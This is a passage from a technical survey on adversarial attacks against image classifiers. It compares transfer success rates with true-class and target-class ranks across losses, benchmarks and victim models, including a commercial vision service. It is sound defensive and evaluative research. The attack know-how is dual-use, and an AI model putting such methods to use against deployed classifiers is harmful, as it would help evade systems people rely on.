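For years, many researchers believed that attacks which did better on the source model did worse on the victim. An early source of this belief is *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs on one Inception-v3 network. They tested these on another Inception-v3 network that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. The budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps of 1/255. The table gives the share of adversarial examples for which the true class was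 not ranked first, or not in the top five.

| Attack | Source, top one | Source, top five | Victim, top one | Victim, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 46% | 52% | 28% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 76% | 51% | 17% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 94% | 32% | 12% |

The final attack steers the image towards the class that the source ranked last. It is the strongest on the source and the weakest on the victim. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that there "might be an inverse relationship" between an attack's strength on the source and its strength on the victim. They suggested overfitting to the source as a possible reason, but did not study it further.

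FGSM and I-FGSM nearly tie on the victim's top-one error but differ by 11 points on its top-five error. An ordinary Inception-v3 leaves the true class out of its top five for about 6% of clean photographs, so FGSM added about 22 points and I-FGSM about 11. Researchers who cited this experiment for its top-one results missed this twofold difference. The top-five results also fit the inverse relationship better than the top-one results.

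*Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* argues for the opposite view. Its step-count experiment showed that I-FGSM can overtake FGSM with enough steps, and its rank results also support this view. Once attacks fool the source every time, they all have a top-one rate of 100% there, so the rate no longer shows which is stronger. The mean rank of the true class can still rise from 390 to 1,000, and attacks that push the true class further down on the source tend to do so on the victim too.

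Part of the evidence is a set of plots showing the source rank and the victim rank rising together as the attack takes more steps, both on average and for one randomly chosen photograph. This evidence is weak because any two quantities that grow with the number of steps, for whatever reason, will rise together. The researchers also do not report a correlation coefficient.

The comparison of losses is better evidence, because the source model, budget and number of steps stay the same. The researchers ran both attacks on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with five victims for each source. In all 20 combinations of source, attack and victim, the mean rank was lowest with CW and highest with RCE, the same order as on the source.

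The true class's ranks on the source and target models are much less closely related across different attacks. I-FGSM with RCE pushes the true class to last place on ResNet-50, the source, but only to a mean rank of 72 on DenseNet-121, which it fools 75.8% of the time. MI-DI-TI with CW pushes it only to 427 on ResNet-50, but to 78 on DenseNet-121, which it fools 98.1% of the time. Across the six combinations of attack and loss, the mean ranks on the two models have a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

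Adding momentum, input diversity and TI to I-FGSM with cross-entropy raises the source rank by only 7%, from 753 to 807, but multiplies the DenseNet-121 rank by more than six. These additions mainly affect how well the perturbation transfers to other models, which the source rank doesn't measure. With RCE, the source rank reaches its maximum of 1,000, so it can't distinguish two RCE attacks, and neither can the top-one rate.

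The 2016 and 2022 results are therefore compatible. Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks that differ in number of steps and in aim, and the stronger ones transferred worse. The 2022 experiments kept the attack fixed and changed its loss, and the stronger versions pushed the true class further down the ranking. Neither result supports a rule for every kind of attack.

The question is still open outside image classification. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network as the source for attacks on a very different type of malware detector, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. FGSM fooled the victim more often than ten-step PGD at all eight budgets they tried. Its best rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. Both figures include the roughly 12% of files that the victim misclassified without any attack.

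PGD's perturbations were about 21% smaller on average, which explains part of the gap. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM leads by 9.2 points. Comparing perturbations of the same overall size, by interpolating between the published rates, cuts the lead to about 3.5 points. But at the largest budget, 0.20, PGD's perturbations are about as large as FGSM's at 0.15, and FGSM still leads by nearly 8 points. Too few steps are unlikely to explain the gap, since PGD's steps added up to two and a half times the budget. Overfitting to the source is more plausible here than in the image experiments, especially since the source network was only 74% accurate.

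*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether source models that are harder to attack produce examples that transfer better. It used nine attacks and 68 defended models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The correlation between the source's robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. The paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor, but correlations of that size suggest that it may increase transfer for some attacks and reduce it for others.

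### Does relative cross-entropy just suit the metric?

RCE lowers the true class's logit, and the mean rank measures how low the true class ranks. An attack will naturally do well on a metric that measures what it was designed to do, so RCE's lead might be weak evidence of its value as an attack.

The 2022 researchers reply that RCE doesn't optimise the rank directly. A rank changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. This doesn't answer the objection, because lowering the true class's logit is a smooth way of pursuing the same goal. They also say that RCE improves every other existing metric. That is slightly overstated, because an attack aimed at the least likely class does better on new label old rank. RCE does best on old label new rank, but that is nearly the same measure as the mean rank.

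Results that RCE did not optimise give a better answer. RCE never had access to the victim models, yet it produced the highest mean rank on all of them. Adding random noise to finished adversarial examples lowered their mean rank on the source model from 390 to 33 for CW, from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 for RCE. Increasing the images' brightness or contrast lowered the rank less and also left the three losses in the same order. RCE's effect on the ranking therefore extends beyond the exact image and network that it optimised.

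This still doesn't make RCE better at changing the label. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzziness-tuned*, tested it with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, and measured only the top-one fooling rate. They used two attacks that extend MI: SINI, which looks ahead along the momentum and averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales, and VMI, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images. The table gives each attack's average ImageNet fooling rate over five victims. The last column is for the paper's own loss, which adjusts the temperature and the weight of the true class's logit.

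| Source | Attack | Cross-entropy | RCE | Tuned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SINI | 58.9% | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| VGG-16 | VMI | 61.2% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SINI | 63.1% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-50 | VMI | 65.2% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-152 | SINI | 60.3% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | VMI | 62.5% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

RCE beats cross-entropy in only two of the six rows, though it did so in six of eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues argue that lowering the true class's logit too far on the source can make the attack fit features that the victim doesn't share. RCE's slow start may also have hurt it in a ten-step test. Their tuned loss beats RCE in every row, but they chose its settings by average success on victim models, which an attacker without access to the victim could not do. RCE has no settings to tune.

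Yang and colleagues did not measure ranks, so their results don't contradict RCE's advantage on rank. They do show that an attack that pushes the true class further down the ranking doesn't necessarily produce more wrong labels, so a researcher has to measure both rank and fooling rate to claim an advantage on both.

### What a true-class rank near 500 means

With MI-DI-TI and RCE, the true class has a mean rank of 483 on DenseNet-121 and 518 on ResNet-152. Both are close to 500.5, the mean rank of a randomly placed class. Mopuri and colleagues wrote that iterative attacks "remove most evidence" for the original label, and a mean rank near 500 suggests that the attack has removed all of it.

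The fooling rates show that some images still contain enough of the original object for the victim model to recognise. By chance, the true class would come first on about one image in 1,000, but it comes first on eight for DenseNet-121 and ten for ResNet-152.

Ranks well beyond 500 don't show that an attack erased information about the true class either. On the source model, ResNet-50, RCE ranked the true class last for almost every image. The last-ranked class on these attacked images is therefore the correct label more often than the top-ranked class is on clean images.

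This is possible because the attacker uses the true class to build the perturbation, which can leave a trace of that class in the image. Kurakin and colleagues observed a similar effect they called label leaking. After they trained an Inception-v3 network partly on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM examples at a budget of 16/255, compared with 76.6% of clean photographs. They think the network learned to recognise the simple pattern that FGSM adds. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied, and with attacks that did not use the true label.

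The best rank for the true class therefore depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to keep the true class out of a list of five tags, 6th place is as good as 1,000th. If the aim is to hide what the photograph shows from someone who can see all the scores, a random rank is better than last place. A rank of 1,000 is best only if the aim is to push the true class as far down as possible. That is a reasonable way to test an attack's strength, but real attackers seldom need it.

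The choice of optimum also affects how results look. The 2022 researchers describe a rank of 483 as very far from the optimal 1,000, whereas their best targeted rank on DenseNet-121, 4.5, is close to the optimal 1. They conclude from this that untargeted attacks have the harder task. The two results are much more alike when measured by how many places the class moved. The true class fell about 480 places from first, and a random target class would have risen about 496 places from its average starting rank of 501.

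### When the two metrics choose different attacks

The results with DenseNet-121 as the source include several real conflicts between the fooling rate and the mean rank. These are the I-FGSM results.

| Victim | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.7%, rank 68 | 85.3%, rank 129 |
| VGG-16 | 84.9%, rank 58 | 83.5%, rank 101 |
| ResNet-152 | 75.3%, rank 40 | 75.1%, rank 72 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.2%, rank 52 | 82.9%, rank 86 |
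| Inception-v3 | 45.7%, rank 14 | 44.1%, rank 19 |

Cross-entropy fools four of the five victims more often, but RCE pushes the true class further down the ranking on average on all five. On ResNet-50, cross-entropy fools the model on 14 more images out of 1,000. Among the images on which each attack succeeds, the true class falls to an average of 78th place with cross-entropy and 151st with RCE. Cross-entropy is the better choice against a filter that acts only on the top label, although a lead of 14 images is small. For attacking a service that returns a long list of possible labels, RCE is probably better.

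Neither metric measures how confident the network is in its wrong answer. The 2022 paper gives the average highest logit that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 assign to adversarial examples made with each loss. For cross-entropy, the averages are 16.9 and 24.1, about as high as on clean photographs or higher. For RCE, they are only 10.3 and 9.5. RCE pushes the true class furthest down, but it therefore probably leaves the network less confident in its wrong label. A system that rejects uncertain predictions might catch more of the RCE examples, even though RCE is the stronger attack by rank.

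### Top-one success is still the norm

In their 2023 survey, Gu and colleagues recommended class rank for deeper insight into transfer, but recent papers have mostly kept to top-one success. Wang and colleagues use only top-one success to measure transfer in their 2026 benchmark. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also uses top-one success, and adds a version that adjusts for how well the victim resists a direct attack. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts how many models in a pool a single attack can fool. This extends the usual success rate to more victims but uses no more of each victim's output.

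Some researchers find top-one success too narrow and have added other measures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, compares success with image quality and perturbation size. Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 increased the transfer success rate on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The study's added measures describe the altered image, not how the victim ranks the classes. A rank or a change in score might have shown whether the larger perturbations had any further effect on the victims.

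*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) is an exception, though it covers targeted attacks. It counts an attack as successful when the target class is among the victim model's top five, and the best of its three methods averaged 30.1% across five victims. It also reports a rate that excludes images whose clean version already had the target class in the top five.

Untargeted attacks would benefit most from a similar change, because the best of them already have top-one fooling rates near 100% on ordinary victim models, as OPS and DRA do on VGG-16 in the 2026 benchmark. The three MI-DI-TI attacks of 2022 came just as close to 100% on DenseNet-121, but their mean ranks differed by a factor of six.

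## Reading targeted results: what rank shows when few attacks reach first place

Many targeted attacks bring the target class to first place on almost no images, so their success rates are all near zero. The target's rank can still distinguish these attacks, but a better rank doesn't always mean that an attack came close to succeeding.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the one the attacker chose. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often the adversarial examples made from each source image would transfer. The average was 8% for untargeted attacks and 2% for targeted ones, and no image had a targeted rate above 60%.

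The 2017 NeurIPS competition that the 1,000-image set comes from produced a similar gap. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences 78% of the time and the best targeted entry 40%. The 40% is a poor measure of transfer because the winning team saw no transfer from its targeted examples and instead attacked several widely used public networks directly, which works if a defender has built on one of them. Every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence.

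A targeted attack can fail because the victim model still recognises the original object. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that a classifier would label it "church". The attack cut the source model's confidence in "bulbul" from 0.96 to zero, but the victim, Inception-v3, still gave that label a confidence of 0.87.

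They also found that wrong labels ranked higher by the source tend to receive more confidence on the victims. On all three victims, the wrong labels that the source ranked 2nd to 500th had higher average confidence than those it ranked 501st to 1,000th, for both clean and attacked images. This is unsurprising for clean images, since networks trained on the same photographs should learn roughly the same resemblances between classes. The target therefore has to outrank the same competing labels again on the victim, where the perturbation is less effective.

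Zeng and colleagues therefore changed the attack to lower the true class's logit while raising the target's. For the last quarter of the steps, it also lowers the logits of ten other high-scoring labels. Those labels are often closely related to the target, so the attack uses only the part of their gradient that is perpendicular to the main one. With ResNet-50 as the source, this raised targeted success from 70.0% to 74.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 61.9% to 63.5% on VGG-16. The gains are modest, so competition from the true class and other high-scoring labels explains only some of the failures.

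### More steps and a simpler loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that researchers had mostly been stopping ordinary targeted attacks too early. Until then, most researchers thought that targeted transfer needed resource-intensive methods, such as a separate image generator for every target class. They combined MI, DI and TI with each of three losses: cross-entropy; the Poincaré-triplet loss, which keeps the gradient large as the image nears the target class and also pushes the image away from the true class; and the Logit loss, which is the target's logit with the sign reversed. The table gives targeted success on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-50 as the source.

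| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré-triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

At 20 steps, the usual limit in earlier work, the three losses are within 3 points of each other. At 300 steps the Logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points.

Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the difference by the size of the gradient. If $p_t$ is the target's probability on the source model and $z_t$ its logit, then

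$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The source soon gives the target a probability close to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero while the Logit gradient stays the same. This can't be the full explanation, because these attacks step by the sign of the gradient, and MI rescales each gradient before adding it to the running sum. A small gradient therefore moves the image as far as a large one. The direction differs too, however. The full cross-entropy gradient is

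$$\nabla L_{CE} = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_t\right)$$

so cross-entropy works on the gap between the target and whichever classes are still closest to it on the source. The Logit loss only raises the target. This fits another of their results, that the CW loss, which also pushes down a rival class, transfers worse than the Logit loss.

The paper used rank, among other measures, to compare the two losses. According to an earlier draft, both losses reached the target perfectly on the source model, so top-one counts could not separate them there. On the victim model, the Logit loss gave the target class a much better rank and much higher confidence than the other loss did.

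They also varied how highly the target ranked on the clean image, this time with 300 steps.

| Target's rank before the attack | Cross-entropy | Poincaré-triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the best loss when the target class starts in 2nd place and the worst when it starts in 10th place or lower. The target's starting rank matters much less with the Logit loss. From the highest-ranked target to the lowest, the number of successful attacks falls by nearly three quarters with cross-entropy, but by only a little over a third with the Logit loss.

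Zeng and colleagues mostly confirm this pattern. Switching from random targets to least-likely ones cut the Logit loss's success from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 from 61.9% to 38.6%. But with Inception-v3 as the source, success on ResNet-50 was slightly higher with least-likely targets (3.8%) than with random ones (2.4%). They noticed that the original label returned less often in those cases. The difference is about 14 images, so it may not mean much.

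### Success rates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested 25 attacks in the targeted setting. The table shows seven of them, with averages over the three convolutional victims and the four transformers. The last column covers four of the five defended victims and gives the highest rate among them.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional victims | Transformers | HGD | AT, RS, NRP, DiffPure |
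|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 2.9% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 80.2% | 3.5% |
| SASD-WS | 90.5% | 76.0% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 0.9% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 56.3% | 2.1% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 0.8% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
| SU | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. M3D trains a generator against two networks at once, so that its perturbations don't depend on one network's quirks. SASD-WS retrains the source model before attacking it, and CFM mixes features from clean images into the source model's calculations. The attack from *Everywhere Attack* (2025) pushes both the whole image and many small regions of it towards the target class. SU attacks the image together with a random crop of it.

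L2T began as an untargeted attack, but in Wang and colleagues' table it beats Everywhere on all seven undefended victims, usually by a wide margin. This result conflicts with their claims that Everywhere is the state of the art among attacks that transform the input and that purpose-built targeted attacks generally beat untargeted ones.

The averages hide large differences among the transformers. L2T reaches the target on 93.6% of images for Visformer but only 41.5% for ViT. That 52-point range is wider than the 9-point gap between L2T's two averages, so measured transfer to transformers depends heavily on which transformer a researcher picks.

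The benchmark's figures for the Logit attack are also hard to reconcile with the 2021 results. The benchmark reports 22.8% on VGG-16, while Zhao, Liu and Larson measured 62.7% with the same source architecture, budget and number of steps. The benchmark builds most attacks of this kind on MI alone, but in the 2021 experiments DI improved targeted transfer more than any other addition. Leaving out DI would explain the lower score on VGG-16 but not the higher one on Inception-v3, where the benchmark reports 19.4% and the 2021 figure is 9.4%. Different weights or image sizes probably matter as well.

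The top-one rate stops being informative on AT, RS, NRP and DiffPure. On AT, L2T scores 0.2% and SU 0.0%, although L2T is about 14 times as successful as SU on undefended victims. L2T may be raising the target class to 5th place on AT or having no effect, and we can't tell which from the table.

OPS, the one attack that does much better on AT, scores between 13% and 34% on the undefended victims but between 36% and 70% on the defended ones, including 45.2% on AT. No other result in the benchmark suggests that AT is easier to push toward a target class than VGG-16. The five scores on defended victims may count any wrong label as a success, since they would be normal as untargeted error rates: AT misclassifies at least 38.4% of images under every untargeted attack. Until someone reruns the test, they are weak evidence that a targeted attack has broken these defences.

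### Ranks behind success rates near zero

*Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* reports both the targeted success rate and the mean rank of the target class. In a targeted attack, a lower rank is better because the goal is to move that class to first place. The experiments used 200 steps, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Attack | Loss | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
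|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Cross-entropy | 0.5%, rank 321 | 0.0%, rank 345 | 0.0%, rank 607 |
| I-FGSM | Poincaré-triplet | 1.6%, rank 236 | 0.5%, rank 310 | 0.0%, rank 582 |
| I-FGSM | RCE | 3.9%, rank 161 | 1.4%, rank 244 | 0.0%, rank 560 |
| MI-DI-TI | Cross-entropy | 38.2%, rank 22 | 10.6%, rank 93 | 3.4%, rank 246 |
| MI-DI-TI | Poincaré-triplet | 55.3%, rank 14 | 14.8%, rank 76 | 6.7%, rank 215 |
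| MI-DI-TI | RCE | 70.2%, rank 4.5 | 27.5%, rank 31 | 9.3%, rank 157 |

With plain I-FGSM, the three losses succeed on only 5, 16 and 39 of the 1,000 images on DenseNet-121, but their mean ranks differ widely. On average, the target ends up twice as far down the list with cross-entropy as with RCE. Mean rank can also distinguish between victim models with the same success rate. Cross-entropy scores zero on both MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but the target's mean rank is 345 on one and 607 on the other.

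For the most successful attacks in the table, mean rank shows how close the failures came to first place. MI-DI-TI with RCE fails to make the target class rank first on 29.8% of images for DenseNet-121. Since the mean rank over all images is only 4.5, the target must rank about 13th on average in those failures, compared with 35th for cross-entropy. This mean also implies that the target is in the top 20 for at least 82% of the images.

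RCE leads here because its targeted version is nearly the same as the Logit loss, since a network's average logit stays close to zero. The two losses also produce similar rates. RCE reaches 70.2%, 59.8% and 9.3% on DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and Zhao, Liu and Larson measured 72.5%, 62.7% and 9.4% for the Logit loss with somewhat different steps.

The 2022 paper's curves show that RCE's lead is largest at $k = 1$ in the targeted tests, but at high values of $k$ in the untargeted tests. Since a targeted attacker wants the target class ranked first, which is what $k = 1$ measures, the question of whether RCE merely suits the rank metric hardly arises for targeted attacks.

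### A mean rank worse than chance

With ResNet-50 as the source, the three plain attacks leave the target class at mean ranks of 560, 582 and 607 on Inception-v3. These are worse than 500.5, the average for a class in a random position. With DenseNet-121 as the source, four plain attacks give mean ranks of 510, 533, 562 and 586, which are also worse than random, so this result is not limited to ResNet-50.

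The larger values mean that either the targets already ranked low on Inception-v3 before the attack or the attacks pushed them down. Chance in drawing the targets can't explain these values, because the average starting rank of 1,000 random wrong classes would fall within about 18 places of 501 in 95% of samples.

The first explanation depends on how the targets were chosen. Each photograph in the image set comes with a target class. Kurakin and colleagues describe the dataset and the rules, but not how the organisers picked the targets. Zeng and colleagues call their main test on this image set "random-target", which suggests that the targets were picked at random.

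The 2021 results allow a rough check of whether the supplied targets are random. If they are, their success rates should match the average over all starting ranks. Interpolating between the six ranks that Zhao, Liu and Larson tested gives averages of 45% for cross-entropy, 55% for the Poincaré-triplet loss and 70% for the Logit loss. With the supplied targets, the rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were 43%, 55% and 73%. The paper doesn't name the pair of models used to test starting ranks, but no other pair in its single-source results comes close to these averages. The supplied targets therefore behave like random ones, at least on DenseNet-121.

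If the 2022 experiments used the same targets, their average starting rank on Inception-v3 was probably near 501, and plain I-FGSM pushed the target down by 60 to 106 places. That would be odd, because perturbations with no target-related effect on Inception-v3 would leave the average at about 501. Some feature of the perturbations would have to make the model rank the target class lower, the opposite of what the attack intended. Alternatively, the targets may have started at, say, 700, and all three attacks moved them about 100 places closer to first.

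The same three numbers are consistent with both of these opposite conclusions. A rank of 560 therefore can't be called partial success without the target class's rank on the clean image, which the paper doesn't report. Running the clean photographs through Inception-v3 once would show which conclusion is right.

Comparing the losses doesn't require the target's starting rank, as long as the attacks use the same images and targets. RCE leaves the target 47 places higher than cross-entropy does, wherever it started. The starting rank also matters less on DenseNet-121, where a rank of 161 is so far from 501 that random targets must have risen a long way.

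### More first places, worse average rank

The loss with the higher success rate can have the worse mean rank. In a 2022 experiment, researchers used MI-DI-TI to attack ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together, then tested the images on MobileNet-v2. The Poincaré-triplet loss had a higher success rate than cross-entropy (24.2% compared with 23.5%) but a worse mean rank (53.3 compared with 43.2).

The success rates differ by 7 images. If those 7 targets moved up from 2nd place to 1st, they improved the mean rank by only 0.007. The gap of 10.1 in the mean rank adds up to 10,100 places over 1,000 images. Twelve images could produce that gap if the Poincaré-triplet loss left their targets in 900th place and cross-entropy left them in 50th. Slightly worse ranks across the failed attacks could also produce it. The mean doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but the median rank or the top-10 and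 top-100 success rates would.

With DenseNet-121 as the only source, the same disagreement appears on four of the five victims.

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré-triplet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7%, rank 79 | 17.8%, rank 84 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.8%, rank 118 | 8.9%, rank 125 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 4.5%, rank 163 | 4.9%, rank 173 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.7%, rank 280 | 3.3%, rank 291 |
| VGG-16 | 10.9%, rank 107 | 10.3%, rank 129 |

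Each difference in success is small, between 4 and 21 images, but the direction is fairly consistent. The Poincaré-triplet loss seems to put a few more targets in first place, but also more of them far down the ranking.

This isn't a fixed property of the loss, though. In a test on vision transformers that used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, cross-entropy succeeded more often than the other loss on ViT-L (41% compared with 37%) but had a worse mean rank (52 compared with 41). In all these comparisons, RCE beats both losses on success rate and mean rank.

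### What a near miss is worth

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign gains nothing if "speed limit" comes second. On this view, only the targeted success rate matters, and mean rank treats failed attacks as partial successes. The 2022 researchers largely agree. They write that measuring targeted attacks at several values of $k$ is "not very meaningful" if only the final label counts, but they defend rank as a source of information about attacks that missed.

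A further reason for scepticism is that a small increase in logit can move a class many places in the middle of the ranking. On clean photographs, DenseNet-121's logits have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the highest logit averages about 16. If the rest roughly follow a bell curve, a class in 501st place has a logit near 0, a class in 321st place about 1.2, and a class in 161st place about 2.5. A target that climbs from 501st to 161st has passed 340 classes but covered only about a sixth of the distance to the top logit. The remaining 160 places take another 13 or 14 points. Describing the RCE result on DenseNet-121 as "a sixth of the way down the list instead of halfway" is accurate, but it makes the attack sound closer to first place than it is.

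The gap between the target class's logit and the highest logit would be a better measure than rank of how close an attack came to succeeding. The gap is zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Rank is easier to compare between networks whose logits have different scales, so there is a case for reporting both.

Some attackers benefit when the target class ranks near the top, even if it isn't first. Zhao, Liu and Larson tested their adversarial images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the list. The Logit loss succeeded on 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy and 8 for the Poincaré-triplet loss. For someone who wants a photograph to turn up in searches for "church", fifth place in such a list may work as well as first, but 160th place is useless.

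The better argument for rank is that it helps researchers develop attacks. To be useful for this, rank should predict which version of a failing attack will work once other parts improve, and the 2022 tables allow a test. With ResNet-50 as the source, plain I-FGSM had a success rate of zero on Inception-v3 with all three losses, but the mean ranks put RCE first, the Poincaré-triplet loss second and cross-entropy third. When the researchers added momentum, input diversity and TI, the success rates followed the same order, at 9.3%, 6.7% and 3.4%.

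The evidence is weaker than it looks, because on the other four victims the tiny success rates of plain I-FGSM already gave the right order, so rank added nothing. When the attack used two source models, the ranks from plain I-FGSM put the Poincaré-triplet loss ahead of cross-entropy on VGG-16 and ResNet-152, but cross-entropy had more successes after the additions. RCE led throughout, so part of the prediction was easy. Still, a researcher working on a victim like AT, where almost every attack scores between 0.0% and 0.3%, has little besides rank for comparing attacks.

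The target's rank would be more useful for diagnosing failed attacks if papers also recorded the true class's rank on the same images. If the target is in 2nd place behind the true class, the victim still classifies the image correctly, as Inception-v3 did with the bulbul, and an attack like that of Zeng and colleagues might fix this. If the target is in 2nd place behind a third class, the perturbation fooled the victim but led it to a label other than the target.

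## Checking which wrong label the victim gives

The classifier in the cat example labelled both altered photographs "lynx". Suppose it had labelled copy A "toaster" instead, with "cat" still in second place. Copy A would still count as a success and the true class would still rank second, even though mistaking a cat for a toaster is a much stranger error.

About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs, as Mopuri and colleagues point out, so an attack can reach a high fooling rate partly by making models mistake one breed for another. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a terrier labelled as a different breed of terrier adds as much to the fooling rate as a terrier labelled as a truck.

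### Following the old label and the new one

Ganeshan and colleagues measured the old label's rank after the attack (OLNR) and the new label's rank before it (NLOR), both on the attacked network itself, without transfer. Three of their four attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. The fourth, their own feature disruptive attack (FDA), does not use the class scores. At each layer, it weakens the activations that were above average for the clean image and strengthens those that were below average. The table gives the results on ResNet-152 with a budget of 4/255 and five steps.

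| Attack | Fooling rate | Old label's new rank | New label's old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 99.5% | 247 | 21 |
| PGD, CW loss | 99.6% | 22 | 5 |
| PGD, least likely class | 88.2% | 90 | 594 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 380 | 413 |

The first two attacks have almost the same fooling rate. But with the CW loss, the old label falls only to 22nd place on average, and the class that replaces it ranked about 5th on average before the attack. Because that average is so low, at most 7% of the new labels came from outside the top 50.

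The least-likely attack has the lowest fooling rate and the most distant new labels, with a mean old rank of 594. It targets the class ranked 1,000th on the clean image, so at most about 59% of the images it fooled can have received the intended label. FDA moves both the old and new labels a long way in the ranking. Its new labels had a mean old rank of 413, not far from the 501 expected for random wrong labels.

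The least-likely attack lost its advantage on a network trained to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial copy. With a budget of 8/255, it changed 51.1% of the labels, but the new labels had ranked only 21st on average before the attack, so at most 2% of them can have been the least likely class. On the same network, the old label's rank after an attack was almost no guide to how unlikely the new label had been before it. Cross-entropy and FDA pushed the old label down about equally, to 78th and 82nd place, but FDA's new labels had ranked 119th on average and cross-entropy's only 22nd.

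Ganeshan and colleagues also made adversarial examples on Inception-v3 and gave them to a captioning system built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people. The score fell from 103 on clean images to 48 with the cross-entropy attack, 47 with the least-likely attack and 5 with FDA. Captions for pure noise scored 3.

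In the classification test on Inception-v3, cross-entropy pushed the old label far down but produced new labels fairly close to it, while the least-likely attack produced more distant new labels but left the old label ranked higher. FDA was the only attack that did well on both ranks and the only one that ruined the captions. This suggests a link between the ranks and the damage to captions, but FDA was designed to disrupt the internal features that a captioning system uses, so the ranks may be a side effect of that disruption.

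### Measuring how far apart two labels are

The new label's rank before the attack measures how close it was to the original label, judged by one network's scores for one photograph. Mopuri and colleagues instead compare the two labels themselves, in two ways.

Their semantic measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general terms such as "animal" to specific ones such as "beagle". The Wu–Palmer similarity of two labels $a$ and $b$ is

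$$\text{Wup}(a, b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a) + d(b)}$$

where $d$ is depth in the tree and $c$ is the deepest category that contains both labels. Two dog breeds share a deep category and score close to 1, while a dog and a truck share only a very general one. An image counts as semantically confused if the old and new labels have a similarity below 0.7:

$$\text{QI-Wup} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Wup(old, new)} < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

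The visual measure uses the weights in the network's last layer. Each class has its own list of weights, $W$, and its logit rises when the image's features line up with that list. If two classes have similar lists, the same features raise both logits. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\text{Vis}(a, b) = \frac{W_a \cdot W_b}{\lVert W_a \rVert \, \lVert W_b \rVert}$$

An image counts as visually confused (QI-Vis = 1) if this similarity is below 0.1.

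About 95% of ImageNet's class pairs fall below each threshold, even though the thresholds look very different. A random wrong label would therefore count as confused about 95% of the time under either measure. An image whose label did not change always scores zero, so an attack's average score cannot exceed its fooling rate. Dividing the average score by the fooling rate gives the share of new labels that are distant from the old ones, which is better for comparing attacks that fool different numbers of images.

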